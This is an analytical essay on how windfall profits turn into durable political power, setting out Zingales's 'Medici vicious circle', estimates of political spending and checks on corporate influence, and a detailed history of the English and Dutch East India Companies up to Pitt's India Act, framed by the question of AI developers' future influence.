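# How windfall profits in one sector became lasting political power, and whether the old limits would hold for AI developers

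## How profits become lasting political power, and how to tell

A windfall profit is a profit far above what a firm needs to stay in business, gained from a new technology, a discovery, a conquest or a legal privilege. Since 1600, several industries and companies have used part of their windfall profits to influence the state, including the chartered trading companies, the American railroads, Standard Oil, the big banks and the oil exporters. They often influenced the same laws, taxes and public contracts that their profits depended on. The subject is relevant again because a few AI developers, the companies that train the leading general-purpose AI models, could come to earn a very large share of economic output.

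### Rents, value added and dominance

Most windfalls fade as competitors copy the product or prices fall. A windfall that lasts is an economic rent, meaning income above what the owner would accept in an open market. Luigi Zingales's *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017) gives the example of the video rental chain Blockbuster. Its idea of renting films in bright, family-friendly shops was easy to copy, but once it had shops across many cities, the network kept rivals out until people could rent films over the internet.

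Comparing a sector with a whole economy requires the sector's value added, which is its revenue minus what its firms buy from other firms. A company that sells $10bn of goods and buys $6bn of parts and services has a value added of $4bn, from which it pays its workers, taxes and owners. The value added of everyone in a country roughly equals its GDP. Revenue is often used instead, but it is a poor substitute. For example, ProMarket, a blog that Zingales co-edits, repeats a count by the advocacy group Global Justice Now in which corporations make up 69 of the world's 100 largest economic entities, with Walmart's $485.9bn of revenue ahead of all but nine countries. The count compares company revenue with government revenue. It doesn't show a company's share of GDP, since most of Walmart's revenue goes to its suppliers.

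Durable political dominance is the power to set or block the rules on a sector, where that power survives changes of government and opposition from most voters or legislators. Plenty of influence falls short of it. Regulatory capture, in which a regulator or legislature serves the industry it should govern, may rest on one friendly minister and end when he leaves. Three tests separate the durable kind from the rest:

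1. The influence survives a change of government. Politicians who campaigned against the sector take office, and its privileges stay.
2. The influence outlasts the windfall. Profits fall back to an ordinary level and the favourable rules remain.
3. The influence blocks rules that a majority wants.

All three tests can mislead. A privilege may survive an election because both parties genuinely approve of it, and a law may outlive the profits behind it because nobody bothers to repeal it. For periods before opinion polls and wide suffrage, the best available evidence of what a majority wanted is usually a recorded vote in the legislature, which may not reflect what the public wanted. Passing one test is therefore weak evidence of a sector's power, but if a sector passes all three against organised opposition, it is hard to explain the result by anything other than power.

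### The Medici vicious circle

Textbook economics assumes that firms take the rules as given, which leaves little room for profits to become political power. Zingales thinks that assumption is fair for a firm in a competitive market. Such a firm earns only enough to stay in business, so it has nothing left to spend on politics. It is also small, and a favourable rule would help its many competitors as much as itself, so its share of the gain would rarely cover the cost of getting the rule.

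A firm with market power can hold its price above its costs without losing its customers to a rival, which gives it a surplus to spend. Market power also makes the firm's promises believable, which is more useful than cash where bribes are illegal and rare. Firms there gain influence largely through promises, such as a well-paid job for an official after he leaves office, and a promise is worth something only if the firm will still exist to keep it. Barriers that keep competitors out make the firm's survival likely.

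Larger profits give a firm's owners more reason to seek political power, as well as more money to do it with. According to ProMarket, when a price is well above the cost of making one more unit, a government can take part of the difference without reducing the firm's output. In a democracy, the government can also claim, with some justification, that it is correcting a monopoly. These excess profits, or rents, are therefore the easiest income to take, and the owners who earn them have the most to fear from a hostile government or from rivals with better political connections. They go into politics to protect themselves, and can then get rules that shut out competitors. This increases their market power and their rents, which fund more political activity. Zingales named this loop the Medici vicious circle, after the banking family that ruled Florence.

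He worries about when a firm starts to defend its position more by lobbying than by making better products. He does not object to market power itself, since the hope of a temporary advantage drives much innovation. He also does not want business out of politics, because a state that faces no organised defenders of property may start seizing it.

How far money and political power reinforce each other depends on conditions outside the market. Zingales says there are six but names five: the main source of political power (armed force in most autocracies, votes in democracies), the state of the media market, the independence of prosecutors and courts, campaign finance law, and the dominant ideology. Electoral law, which he discusses later, may be the sixth. Several of these can weaken the link between money and power in one way and strengthen it in another. A press free of government censorship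 may still belong to a few well-connected families. Public campaign funding strengthens the politicians who control it, while private funding strengthens donors. Proportional representation lets new parties in, but special interests can easily take over small parties.

Some firms also have more political influence than others under the same conditions. Besides a firm's likely long life, Zingales lists its power over the job market in a particular specialism, its ability to present its own interest as a noble cause, and its control over its public image through jobs, data, advertising, media and research funding. Size and concentration help with all of these.

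His evidence is weaker than his argument. Much of it consists of episodes in which business got its way, which cannot show how often business loses. He also cites some measurements. One study found that banks that lobbied were 44.7% less likely to face enforcement actions. Another found that the shares of companies whose executives visited the White House gained an extra 1% over the next two months, though executives may get invitations when their companies' prospects are already improving. His claim that American firms have gained market power rests partly on Simcha Barkai's estimate that pure profits, what remains after paying for labour and capital, rose from 2% of GDP in 1984 to 16% in 2014. That estimate depends on the assumed cost of capital.

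### Routes from money to power

Companies and their owners can gain political power in several ways. A company can lend to a government that is short of cash and ask for a privilege in return, or it can bribe officials. Its owners can take seats in the legislature, or run the country, as Silvio Berlusconi did in Italy. They can also pay for campaigns. Since court rulings in 2010, donors in the United States may give unlimited sums to super PACs, committees that may spend without limit on elections but may not give to candidates, according to *How US midterms have cost a record $12bn* (2026), an Al Jazeera report reprinted by the Dominican Republic Post. Expertise is a less visible source of influence. Officials who must write rules for a complicated industry turn to the people who understand it, and those people often work in the industry or hope to. A government may also protect a firm without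 being asked, because the firm's collapse would hurt everyone else. A town's main employer has a small version of this power, even if it sells its goods in a fiercely competitive market.

### What influence is worth to a sector

Suppose a proposed rule would cost a firm $100m and has an even chance of passing. If lobbying would cut that chance to 40%, the lobbying saves the firm $10m on average, and the firm should pay anything up to $10m for it. In general,

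most a firm will pay = what it has at stake × the change in its odds of winning.

The same calculation can be applied to a whole sector. US GDP ran at about $33 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2026, according to Equibles' *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)* data series. If a rule would take a tenth of the sector's value added every year for ten years, the stake equals one full year of value added. The table shows the most the sector would pay if its money moved the odds by ten percentage points, and by one.

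| Sector's share of GDP | Value added per year | Ceiling, odds move 10 points | Ceiling, odds move 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $33bn | $3.3bn | $0.33bn |
| 1% | $330bn | $33bn | $3.3bn |
| 10% | $3,300bn | $330bn | $33bn |

For comparison, spending on the 2024 federal elections totalled $15.9bn, including $5.5bn on the presidential race, according to figures from the research group OpenSecrets reported in PBS's *The cost of this election* (2024). *2024 election spending* (Bryner and Glavin, 2024) puts the 2020 cycle higher, at $18.3bn in 2024 dollars. The 2026 midterms cost close to $12bn, according to the Dominican Republic Post.

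If money shifts the odds by ten points, a sector at 0.1% of GDP could justify spending about a fifth of what all candidates, parties and outside groups together spent in 2024, so it would have to pick its races. A sector at roughly 0.5% of GDP could justify matching the 2024 total, and one at 10% could justify spending about 21 times as much. Even if money moved the odds by only one point, the sector at 10% could justify spending about twice the 2024 total.

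These figures are generous upper limits. Discounting future losses at 5% a year lowers each one by a little under a quarter. Most value added in an ordinary industry goes to wages, and a rule can take a tenth of value added for ten years only if the sector earns that much rent. Opponents can also spend money, and the firms in a sector may not cooperate. If they don't, each will pay for its own share of the benefit and hope the others cover the rest, so ten equal firms may spend far less than one firm that holds the entire sector.

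### Why observed spending is so small

Real donors give far less than such ceilings. The economist Gordon Tullock noted in 1972 that US campaigns cost about $200m, while the public spending and regulation supposedly for sale ran to hundreds of billions. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002) found that the gap persisted. Campaigns for the 2000 national elections raised and spent $3bn, in a year when the federal government spent $2 trillion. Defence contractors gave $13.2m, and the government bought $134bn of equipment and services from the industry, about $10,000 for every dollar given.

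Sugar is the oddest case. Producers contributed $192,000 in 1985 and kept a subsidy worth more than $5bn over five years. If they gave as much as they thought the influence was worth, they must have believed that the money raised their odds of keeping the subsidy by about four thousandths of a percentage point. Yet Thomas Stratmann, whom the same paper cites, estimates that the contributions decided the vote. The subsidy survived by 267 votes to 146, and he estimates that it would have lost by 210 to 203 without them.

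Legal limits do not explain the gap. Companies, unions and other groups gave to candidates through political action committees (PACs), and only 4% of PAC contributions came near the $10,000 limit. About 40% of Fortune 500 companies had no PAC at all.

Ansolabehere and colleagues conclude that firms give little because money buys little. They surveyed nearly 40 articles on PAC money and votes in Congress, and in three out of four instances contributions had no statistically significant effect or an effect in the wrong direction. They then tested the House of Representatives from 1978 to 1994, using the scores from 0 to 100 that the US Chamber of Commerce gives members for voting its way. In the simplest version of the test, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs moved a member's score by at most two points, while replacing the member with one from the other party moved it by more than 30. When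 they compared each member only with himself over time, the effect of money disappeared. They argue that most giving is a kind of consumption, more like donating to charity than investing. Some 21 million Americans gave an average of about $115 in the 2000 cycle, which is too little to buy a subsidy.

This work is careful, but it measures only the most visible step in lawmaking. A member's voting record doesn't show when a donor has kept a bill from reaching the floor or persuaded an agency not to enforce a law. An account based on small donors also fits less well now that independent expenditures, meaning election spending not coordinated with a candidate, have grown. PACs spent about $20m this way in the 2000 cycle, while the FEC, the federal election regulator, counted $4.4bn from all sources in 2023–24. Still, total election spending of $15.9bn in 2024 was only about 0.05% of GDP, so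 it remains a puzzle why political spending is so small.

Zingales instead sees the small sums as a sign of strength. Google, with $80bn of revenue in 2014, spent $16m on lobbying. He argues that the public is so disorganised that a company can often prevail with very little effort. He adds that the main threat, that an official who crosses an industry will find no job there afterwards, costs nothing so long as officials believe it. He compares this to the power of a Mafia boss, which nobody would measure by the bribes he pays. But this argument fits any evidence, because both large and small spending would count as signs of power. Zingales's remedy is to judge by results. For example, Congress lengthened copyright, even for authors already dead, each time Disney's rights in Mickey Mouse were about to expire.

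A third explanation is that political spending rises when the government becomes weaker relative to the total value of what is open to contest. *Inside the West Wing* (2022) models a government that has limited political capital and can make deals with interest groups before any open fight. A strong government gives way early on some laws and fights only where it will win, so the groups never need to spend much. If the model is right, a sudden jump in a sector's political spending may mean that the stakes have outgrown the government's ability to settle matters quietly.

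If money barely moves votes, the ceilings in the table above shrink towards zero, however large the sector. If a threat or a quiet deal is enough, a sector gets what it wants for far less than its ceiling. Either way, the size of a political budget is a weak measure of power, so the three tests of durability are based on which rules survive, not on money.

### Eight checks

A check is anything that limits a sector's political power. Eight of them recur:

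- Rival interests: other wealthy groups lose by the sector's privileges and organise against it.
- Fiscal independence: the government can raise money without the sector.
- Expiring privilege: a right lapses unless the state renews it, as with a fixed-term charter, the grant from a crown or parliament that gives a company its existence and privileges.
- Electoral backlash: voters, the press and scandal make friendship with the sector costly for politicians.
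- Legal restraint: courts, antitrust law, regulation and limits on political money constrain what the sector may do.
- Substitution: new competitors or technologies remove the sector's rents.
- Need for people: the sector or the government depends on workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate.
- Control of force: the state commands the police and the army, and the sector does not.

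Some of these checks depend on others. A government that relies on one industry for its loans will find it hard to let that industry's privileges expire, and a court order against a company has little effect unless someone can enforce it. A rentier state, which lives mainly on resource income and has little need to tax its citizens, may have plenty of money but lack the restraint that comes from needing them.

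## Chartered trading companies and the governments that needed their money, 1600–1757

Chartered trading companies got their windfalls directly from the state. In 1600 Elizabeth I chartered a group of London merchants as the East India Company and gave them the sole right to trade between England and everywhere from the Cape of Good Hope east to the Straits of Magellan, an area that includes all of Asia. Shareholders above a minimum holding elected the governor and directors. *The East Indian Monopoly and the Transition from Limited Access in England* (Bogart, 2017) cites a count of 28 chartered companies in English foreign trade between 1555 and 1640, most of them with a monopoly over one region.

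### What each side got from the charter

The crown got money and some free defence. The company paid special customs duties, gave up a share of the prizes from ships it captured, lent in emergencies, and fought other Europeans in Asia at its own expense. Bogart (2015), a working-paper version of the same study, adds that customs officers could easily spot a large company's ships, while small traders could disguise theirs and dodge the duties. A monarch could also grant a monopoly to supporters. The company's first governor, Thomas Smythe, held several royal posts, and his father had improved Elizabeth's customs collection. Trade in Asia also needed armed ships and forts, which each merchant in an open trade would have left the others to pay for.

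The trade could be very profitable for the merchants. A House of Commons committee that inspected the company's books in 1698 found an original stock of £369,891 and dividends of 390½% from October 1661 onwards, according to British History Online's *House of Commons Journal Volume 12*. The company's share price rose from around £80 in 1672 to £365 in 1681.

But nobody could hold the crown to its side of the bargain. The first charter ran for 15 years, and the monarch could cancel it at two years' notice. In 1609 James I made the monopoly perpetual, but he or his heirs could still end it if they decided it was unprofitable to the crown or the realm, and the crown was the party most likely to gain from cancelling.

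### Licensed rivals, forced loans and gifts

James had already begun making exceptions. In 1604 he licensed Sir Edward Michelborne, a client of the Lord Treasurer, to trade with China, Japan and Korea, all inside the company's territory. He licensed another group in 1607. In 1617, as king of Scotland, he chartered a Scottish East India Company, which did not technically breach his English grant. The East India Company and the Levant Company, which traded with the eastern Mediterranean, had to buy out the Scottish licence. The English called such rivals interlopers, whether or not they had the king's permission.

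James I and his son Charles I both offered to become partners in the East India Company. The directors refused, fearing that the crown would end up owning everything. In 1635 Charles licensed a rival syndicate, the Courteen Association, and received a credit of £10,000 in its stock. When the company complained, he replied that the ships were only going on a voyage of discovery.

As Charles's quarrel with Parliament worsened, he needed more money. He raised the customs duty on pepper by 70% in 1636, and in 1641 he made the company hand over its stock of pepper, worth £63,283, as a loan. The company eventually recovered about half. Parliament treated the company little better during the civil war. In 1643 it dismissed the governor and demanded £10,000, but settled for half.

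After Parliament executed the king in 1649, the East India Company tried lending to the new rulers in return for protection, but rivals could offer money too. The Assada Adventurers, a group that wanted to send ships to Asia, offered the Council of State £4,000. The company offered £6,000, and the council told the two to merge. The company lent another £50,000 in 1655 and received a new charter from Oliver Cromwell in 1657. Cromwell died the next year, and his son Richard soon licensed another outsider. In 1659 a new council demanded £30,000 and accepted £15,000, in a year when total tax revenue was £1.2m. Charles II came to the throne in 1660 and cancelled both the loans and the charter.

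The company started again with gifts, giving the new king plate worth about £3,000 and his brother James £1,000 in cash. A new charter soon followed. The company lent Charles £120,000 in 1666 and 1667 and £150,000 in 1676 and 1678, and this time it got specific things in return. After the 1676 loan the king ordered the withdrawal of lawsuits over the company's captured ships and confirmed its privileges, which interlopers, the Levant Company and the wool industry were campaigning against. When a new syndicate raised £1m and asked for its own charter, the company gave Charles 10,000 guineas and promised a similar gift every New Year's Day for the rest of his reign. The king turned the syndicate down.

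*Pressure from Leadenhall* (Sherman 1976) describes the relationship between the king and the East India Company as a practical exchange. The king got revenue and an ally against the Dutch. The company got laws against interlopers and permission to pay for Asian goods in cash, which many people thought impoverished the country. The company was also careful about how it gave presents to individuals. When it suspected that the Lord High Treasurer might not like to accept one, it could give one to his wife.

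A change in its own finances made the company a better lender. Until 1657 investors put money into funds that the company wound up after a set number of years. From then on the money gradually became permanent, and investors who wanted out had to sell their shares to someone else. Bogart credits Cromwell's charter with the change, but Jennings (2024), in *The English East India Company's Transition to a Permanent Capital, 1600-1685*, points out that the charter is lost and thinks it unlikely to have had that effect. He argues that the company made its capital permanent step by step, through its own rules. Zingales argues that a long future makes a firm's promises believable, and the company had one by the 1660s. The governments it dealt with had no such security and repeatedly failed to keep their promises.

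### The fight of the 1690s

The company's closeness to Charles II and James II became a liability after the revolution of 1688. Josiah Child, its governor in the early 1680s, strongly supported Charles. Directors who favoured the Whigs, the party that wanted to limit royal power, sold their shares and left, including Thomas Papillon. In 1687 the new king, James, acquired £7,000 of company stock, and Scott (1912), in *The Constitution and Finance of English, Scottish and Irish Joint-Stock Companies*, found no sign in the Exchequer accounts that he had paid for it. The revolution drove James into exile and put William III on the throne. Papillon and several of the company's other enemies sat in the new Parliament.

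Papillon's syndicate raised £180,000 to influence Parliament. In public it demanded a new company, but Scott thinks it really aimed to take over the old one. The terms it got the Privy Council to adopt in 1692 support his view. They would have at least doubled the old company's capital and limited each investor to £10,000 of stock. Anyone with more would have had to sell the excess at face value, when the market price was about 150% of that. No investor could have cast more than five votes, and Child's opponents alleged that he had about sixty.

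The company replied that shares were property like any other. It argued that no one forced a gentleman with a very large estate to sell part of it to make way for other buyers, so no one should force a merchant to sell his stock. Meanwhile the syndicate spread bad news to push down the share price. There was plenty of bad news to spread, since war with France and trouble in India meant that only two of the company's ships came home in 1690, against fourteen for its Dutch rival. The company paid a 50% dividend early in 1691 to support the price.

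The Commons asked William to dissolve the company. He answered that the law required three years' notice and suggested legislation instead. In March 1693 the company missed the deadline for the first instalment of a new tax and so forfeited its charter. It needed a new one from the king, and its secret spending rose sharply.

### The 1695 inquiry

In March 1695 a Commons committee under Paul Foley examined the East India Company's books. According to its report, in British History Online's *House of Commons Journal Volume 11*, the company had spent £107,013 on "special service" between 1688 and 1694, including £80,468 in 1693 alone. Earlier governors had told the directors where such money went, but Sir Thomas Cooke, the governor in 1693, gave them only totals. Another £90,000 had left the company on Cooke's own notes, and he had told a colleague that it was to reward certain people if a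 bill in the company's favour passed. The two sums come to about £197,000. Bogart reports that the company's accusers put its spending on the king and members of Parliament (MPs) at £200,000 or more.

Some payments took the form of ordinary business. The company agreed to pay £12,000 for 200 tons of saltpetre that cost £2,000 to buy in India, and it would owe £10,000 of that price even if the ship sank. One witness believed the profit was meant for some other gentlemen, not for Thomas Colston, who held the bond.

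The Commons sent Cooke to the Tower of London for refusing to say who got the money, and he talked only after Parliament passed an act protecting him from punishment. His evidence and that of his agents is in British History Online's *Second parliament of King William*, a history of the session published in 1742. Cooke believed that £10,000 had reached William as a customary present. He had given £12,000 to Richard Acton, who claimed to have friends with influence over MPs, but Cooke thought the money had done no good. Another £40,000 went to Sir Basil Firebrace, who insisted he had earned nearly all of it for himself. Firebrace had heard that the Earl of Portland, one of William's closest advisers, had refused £50,000.

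The most damaging evidence concerned the Duke of Leeds, the Lord President of the Council. Firebrace gave notes for 5,500 guineas to the duke's friend Charles Bates, and said that afterwards he had free access to Leeds and found him willing to help. The duke's servant cashed the notes. As the inquiry progressed, Bates returned 4,400 guineas, and he later admitted that the same servant had brought them to him. The Commons impeached Leeds, who swore that he had never touched a penny. One member asked what law made it a crime to take money at court. The servant then vanished, and the king ended the session on 3 May, before any trial.

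The committee's figures for the money that left the company's accounts are good evidence, because they came from the company's own books. It is much less certain who received the money. The witnesses were often repeating hearsay, and the middlemen had reasons to lie about what they had kept. Foley's committee chose not to question five of the directors because they were MPs. The joint committee that heard Cooke included Papillon himself, and Charles Montagu, a leading Whig who soon backed a rival company.

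The spending bought less than the company hoped. William granted a new charter in 1693, but Parliament never passed the act that would have secured the monopoly. In its next session, the Commons resolved that all English subjects had an equal right to trade with the East Indies unless an act of Parliament forbade it.

### The monopoly goes to the higher bidder

A loan mattered far more than the bribes. In 1697 the government spent £7.9m, mostly because of the war with France, and raised only £3.3m in taxes. William let the company know that he expected a loan, and according to Bogart it offered £500,000 at 4% interest. British History Online's *House of Commons Journal Volume 12* records a formal offer of £700,000 in May 1698, in return for 31 years of exclusive trade. A syndicate with strong Whig connections offered £2m at 8% for the monopoly.

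The syndicate's loan cost the government £160,000 a year in interest, against £20,000 for the smaller loan that Bogart reports. But the syndicate's loan equalled about three-fifths of a year's tax revenue, and the government needed the larger sum despite the higher interest. Parliament accepted the offer and passed the *East India Company Act 1697*, whose full title covers both the raising of up to £2m and "settling the Trade to the East Indies". The Act gave a new company the exclusive right to the trade and let the old one continue only until September 1701.

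Party mattered as well as money. Bogart searched the biographies of every MP to find who had spoken, made a motion or counted votes for or against the old company. The Tories, traditionally closer to the crown, were the company's main allies.

| Parliament | Majority party | MPs acting for the company | Share of them in the majority party | MPs acting against it | Share of them in the majority party |
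|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1690–95 | Tory | 51 | 59% | 84 | 24% |
| 1695–1700 | Whig | 31 | 23% | 26 | 62% |
| 1701 | Tory | 10 | 100% | 3 | 0% |

The differences between supporters and opponents in the first two periods are too large to be chance. The counts cover only MPs active on the subject, and a member who acted in several sessions is counted several times, so they don't show how the whole House would have voted. The company had fewer active supporters than opponents in 1690–95. It kept its trade while the Tories were in power and lost its monopoly under the Whigs. By the tests of durability, its influence in the 1690s did not survive a change of government.

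The old company recovered when the Tories regained a slight majority in 1701, and it used the opening to negotiate a merger with the new one. Most of its challengers over the century had wanted a share of the monopoly rather than open trade, so a merger suited both sides. Rival interests therefore strongly checked the company's owners but did little to limit the monopoly itself.

### From forced loans to the three per cent consol

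Just before the two companies completed their merger in 1709, Queen Anne's government, at war again, demanded an interest-free loan of £1.2m. In exchange, it confirmed the United Company's monopoly for at least 18 years. The government now owed the company £3.2m. If the earlier £2m still carried 8% interest, the average rate on the whole debt fell to 5%.

The debt also protected the company. After the 18 years, ministers could end the monopoly only by giving three years' notice and repaying all £3.2m, more than half of the tax revenue for 1710. Parliament extended the guarantee in 1712. In 1730 merchants from London, Bristol and Liverpool tried to get around this by offering to repay the debt themselves, in five instalments, at a lower rate of interest to the government. They wanted a new company that would license any trader for a fee.

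The merchants petitioned at a good moment. Since 1715 the company had moved deliberately towards the Whigs, who now held a lasting majority under the prime minister, Robert Walpole. In the Parliament of 1722–27 about 67% of the company's current or former directors in the Commons were Whigs, compared with 56% of all MPs, but after the 1727 election the directors' figure fell to 28%. Several Tories and a group of dissident Whigs, who thought Walpole corrupt, supported the merchants, but the Commons rejected their petition by 223 votes to 138. The company paid £200,000 and accepted a lower interest rate on the government's debt to it, and Parliament extended its monopoly until at least 1769. By the 1740s 83% of its directors in the Commons were Whigs.

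In 1744 war led the government to force one more loan from the company, of £1m at 3%, which covered just over a tenth of the government's deficit. In return, the company's trading rights were extended to at least 1780. Parliament kept this promise and passed no law changing those rights until 1781. The government did not make the company lend during the Seven Years' War of 1756–63, although it had done so in every earlier war of the century.

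Bogart attributes the change largely to the consol, a government bond that paid 3% a year and had no repayment date, though the government could buy it back. In an emergency, the army, navy and Treasury could now pay with short-term bills, and the government could later redeem those bills by selling consols to the public. Tax revenue per person had also risen by more than 60% between 1690 and 1750, so investors could expect to receive their interest.

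### Why the monopoly was safest when ministers needed it least

A government desperate for money can gain a great deal by breaking its word once. The syndicate of the 1690s could charge 8% because ministers had few other ways to find £2m. Once the public would lend at 3%, the same sum cost £60,000 a year instead of £160,000, and ministers would have had no reason to accept a rival's loan on the old terms. The company's own loans also became less important, falling from about 23% of a year's tax revenue in 1709 (£1.2m) to about 17% in 1744 (£1m). Customs duties on its trade, meanwhile, brought in a steady 5–7% of government revenue. Ministers had a good reason to keep the company in business and no urgent reason to demand more money from it.

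The state's fiscal independence did not check the company's power, at least at first. It ended the forced loans, but it also removed the opening that rivals had used to attack the monopoly. A state that could borrow from anyone could let a privilege run to the end of its term, so the company's opponents had to wait for the expiry date and win the argument in Parliament.

Politics may explain the East India Company's security as much as finance does. By the 1750s the Whigs had held the Commons for over 35 years, and most Tories no longer wanted to overturn the system. Political stability and cheap borrowing arrived in the same decades, and the history of one company is not enough to separate their effects. The company also never faced a change of party in this period, so its security under the Whigs does not show that it could have survived one. Its conquest of Bengal, which began in 1757,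 then changed what it could offer the state.

### The Dutch company and the families that governed

The Dutch East India Company had a closer and calmer relationship with its government. In 1602 the States General, the assembly of the Dutch provinces, pushed competing companies from several cities to merge into one firm with a 21-year monopoly on Asian trade. Six city chambers ran it, and a central board of seventeen directors set its policy. The directors came from the same merchant families as the city councillors. In Amsterdam, the burgomasters, who headed the city government, filled vacant directors' seats from a shortlist, and some burgomasters were directors themselves. These families also sent delegates to the provincial and national assemblies that renewed the company's charter.

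The company still paid for its charter renewals, including 1.5 million guilders for one in the 1640s, and it supplied ships and money in wartime. But it didn't face an auction like the one in England in the 1690s. The people who could have sold the monopoly to a rival had friends and relatives in the company, and often their own money.

Shareholders had little oversight of the Dutch East India Company's directors. The 1602 charter promised investors a full public account after ten years and the chance to withdraw their money, but the States General released the directors from the promise and the money stayed in. Jennings attributes this early move to permanent capital to the need to pay for forts and wars over long periods. That need was real, but the change also left shareholders with no way to discipline the directors except by selling their shares.

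When the Dutch company's charter came up for renewal in the early 1620s, angry investors published pamphlets accusing the directors of hiding the books and profiting privately from the company's trade. The States General renewed the charter with modest reforms, including a committee of large shareholders who could inspect the accounts but had to keep what they saw secret. In England, it took a party fight to expose the English company's secret payments, and the people who exposed them wanted the trade for themselves. For most of the Dutch company's life, nobody with power over it had a similar motive to expose its dealings.

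In the eighteenth century the company kept paying large dividends while its debts grew. During the war with Britain from 1780 to 1784, it lost ships and was cut off from Asia, and it survived only with public support. It is hard to say how much lax oversight contributed to the collapse compared with the war, rising costs and British competition. The company lost its political protection in 1795, when a revolution with French military support removed the old governing families from power. The new Batavian Republic replaced the directors with a state committee in 1796, let the charter lapse at the end of 1799, and took over the company's debts and its possessions in Asia.

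## The East India Company as a territorial ruler, 1757–1858

Until 1757 the East India Company made its money by buying goods in Asia and selling them in London. That year Robert Clive, a company official turned soldier, defeated the nawab, or ruler, of Bengal at the Battle of Plassey. A second victory at Buxar in 1764 left the company in control of the taxes of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, according to UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company*. The company now had this windfall as well as its trading monopoly, and the people it taxed had no part in British politics.

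### Who got Bengal's money

Some of the money went to the company's employees in India. UK Parliament's *The East India Company and public opinion* attributes their fortunes to corrupt trade and similar practices. Wars in India absorbed much of the rest. The company could use any remaining surplus to buy Indian goods and sell them in London. Henry Dundas, who ran Indian policy for the government in the 1790s, wanted to keep the company's import monopoly because he thought it was the best way to bring the surplus to Britain.

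Shareholders gained less than the size of the conquest suggests. *The East India Company 1784-1834* (Philips 1940) points out that Parliament fixed the dividend at 8% in 1784 and 10½% in 1793, and that the company paid it from its profits on Chinese tea. A Commons committee reported in 1811 that since 1792 the company's trade had put £1.6m more into governing India than it had taken out. By then Indian taxes did not cover the cost of the wars.

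From 1767 the British government claimed a share of the company's gains, making it pay £400,000 a year and attaching conditions to its dividends, as Bogart describes. The payment was about 3.6% of the state's revenue in 1770, on top of the 7.5% that came from customs duties on the company's trade. The payments lasted only a few years. In 1772 the company ran into a financial crisis, mainly because of its wars and partly because of the payments.

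In 1773 the government lent the company £1.4m. For most of the previous 130 years, the company had made emergency loans to the government. The government also gave the company new privileges in selling tea to North America, which led to the Boston Tea Party. In return for the loan, the company had to recognise the British state's ultimate authority over its Indian territories. The Regulating Act of the same year created a governor-general and a council of four to oversee those territories. The prime minister, Lord North, said that the Crown would govern them better than the directors did, but he left the directors in charge.

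The company repaid the loan in 1777. Its monopoly was secure only until 1780, and North wanted a loan of £2m, later reduced to £1.4m, to renew it. When the directors refused, he threatened to end the charter, and the opposition party in Parliament sided with the company. North settled in 1781 for a single payment of £400,000 and three-quarters of any dividend above 8%. The company didn't pay the full £400,000, and it fell behind on its customs duties throughout the 1780s.

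Bogart gives two reasons for the government's weakness. Britain needed the company, which paid for the army in Asia, to keep the French out of India, and the company had more than 60 friends in the House of Commons. The first reason probably mattered more. In 1698 ministers could sell the monopoly to a rival syndicate because it had money to lend, but in 1781 no rival had an army in Bengal that could replace the company's.

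### The nabobs

The British called Company servants who came home rich "nabobs", a corruption of nawab. Many of them went into politics. Philips thinks they found retirement dull after the power they had held in India, that votes in the Company and seats in Parliament were easy to buy, and that both led to titles. *The Rise and Fall of the Nabob* (Roy 2025) describes how writers and actors turned these men with unexplained wealth into stock villains who threatened the social order.

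Critics feared that the nabobs, their agents and the people they bribed would form an East Indian interest that nobody could defeat in Parliament. The MP Edmund Burke warned that they had united into "one great, and in my opinion, formidable club". After the 1784 election a newspaper accused a "Bengal Club" of getting 74 supporters of the new prime minister, William Pitt, into the Commons, which the club denied.

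The real numbers were smaller. Philips lists about 40 members of what he calls the Indian interest who sat in the 558-seat House at some point between 1784 and 1790. Eight of them belonged only through a relative. He separately counts a City and shipping interest of directors, ship captains, shipowners and London merchants who had grown rich from the company's business at home.

Neither group voted as a bloc. In November 1783 the Indian interest had 31 MPs, of whom 20 supported the government led by Charles James Fox and Lord North and 7 opposed it. After the 1784 election, 17 supported Pitt and 7 supported Fox. Philips concludes that the East India MPs had no party organisation and seldom cooperated except on Indian affairs, when they could put heavy pressure on a government. They often disagreed about India too. The friends of Warren Hastings, the governor-general, and the creditors of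 the nawab of Arcot formed separate factions.

### Fox's bill and Pitt's Act

The disagreements showed in late 1783, when Fox introduced bills to put the company under much tighter government control. The shareholders opposed him almost unanimously, and so did 14 of the 23 directors whose views Philips gives. The company campaigned loudly, but at least half of the East India MPs backed the bills, which passed the Commons by comfortable majorities.

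The company's allies stopped the bills in the House of Lords. John Robinson, who had managed the company's elections for North and had just changed sides, canvassed the Lords in early December. He concluded that they would reject the bills if King George III made his disapproval clear. The king did so, the Lords voted the bills down, and Pitt became prime minister before the end of the month.

The defeat of Fox's India Bill in 1783 was the closest the company came to passing the hardest test of dominance, which is blocking a rule that a majority wanted. But its lobbying succeeded because the king also wanted to be rid of Fox, and even then the company's own MPs had split.

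Money helped Pitt in the general election that followed. Robinson told him that about 72 seats could be bought, and East India candidates won 20 of them. Philips counts at least 36 East India MPs on Pitt's side in the new House, against 14 for Fox.

Pitt had learned from Fox's defeat to leave alone the company's patronage, the right to appoint people to posts in India, which was the directors' most valuable possession. His India Act of 1784 let the directors keep their patronage and their trade, but put the government of India under a Board of Control of six privy councillors chosen by the king. The shareholders could no longer overturn a decision on which the directors and the Board agreed.

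Pitt and Dundas got this past a suspicious company through the way they drafted the bill. The directors asked them to delete the word "direct" from the Board's powers because it might allow the Board to start policies of its own, and Dundas refused. The directors also feared secret orders about war and peace, and Dundas agreed that such orders would go through all 24 directors, but the final Act sent them through a committee of three. The directors could appeal to the Privy Council if they thought the Board had gone too far, but all six Board members belonged to the Privy Council. Philips calls the bill "a clever, dishonest bill".

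A smaller group, the creditors of the nawab of Arcot, gained much more from the new government than the directors did. The nawab, who ruled the Carnatic in south-east India, had borrowed huge sums at very high interest, mostly from company servants, and had signed over his territory's land taxes as security. At least 13 MPs were among his creditors in July 1784. Pitt's Act required the directors to find out which of the debts were genuine. Instead, the Board rewrote the directors' instructions to India to accept every debt and set aside £480,000 a year for twenty years to pay them. The directors wanted an inquiry into the most suspect loan, but the Board overruled them.

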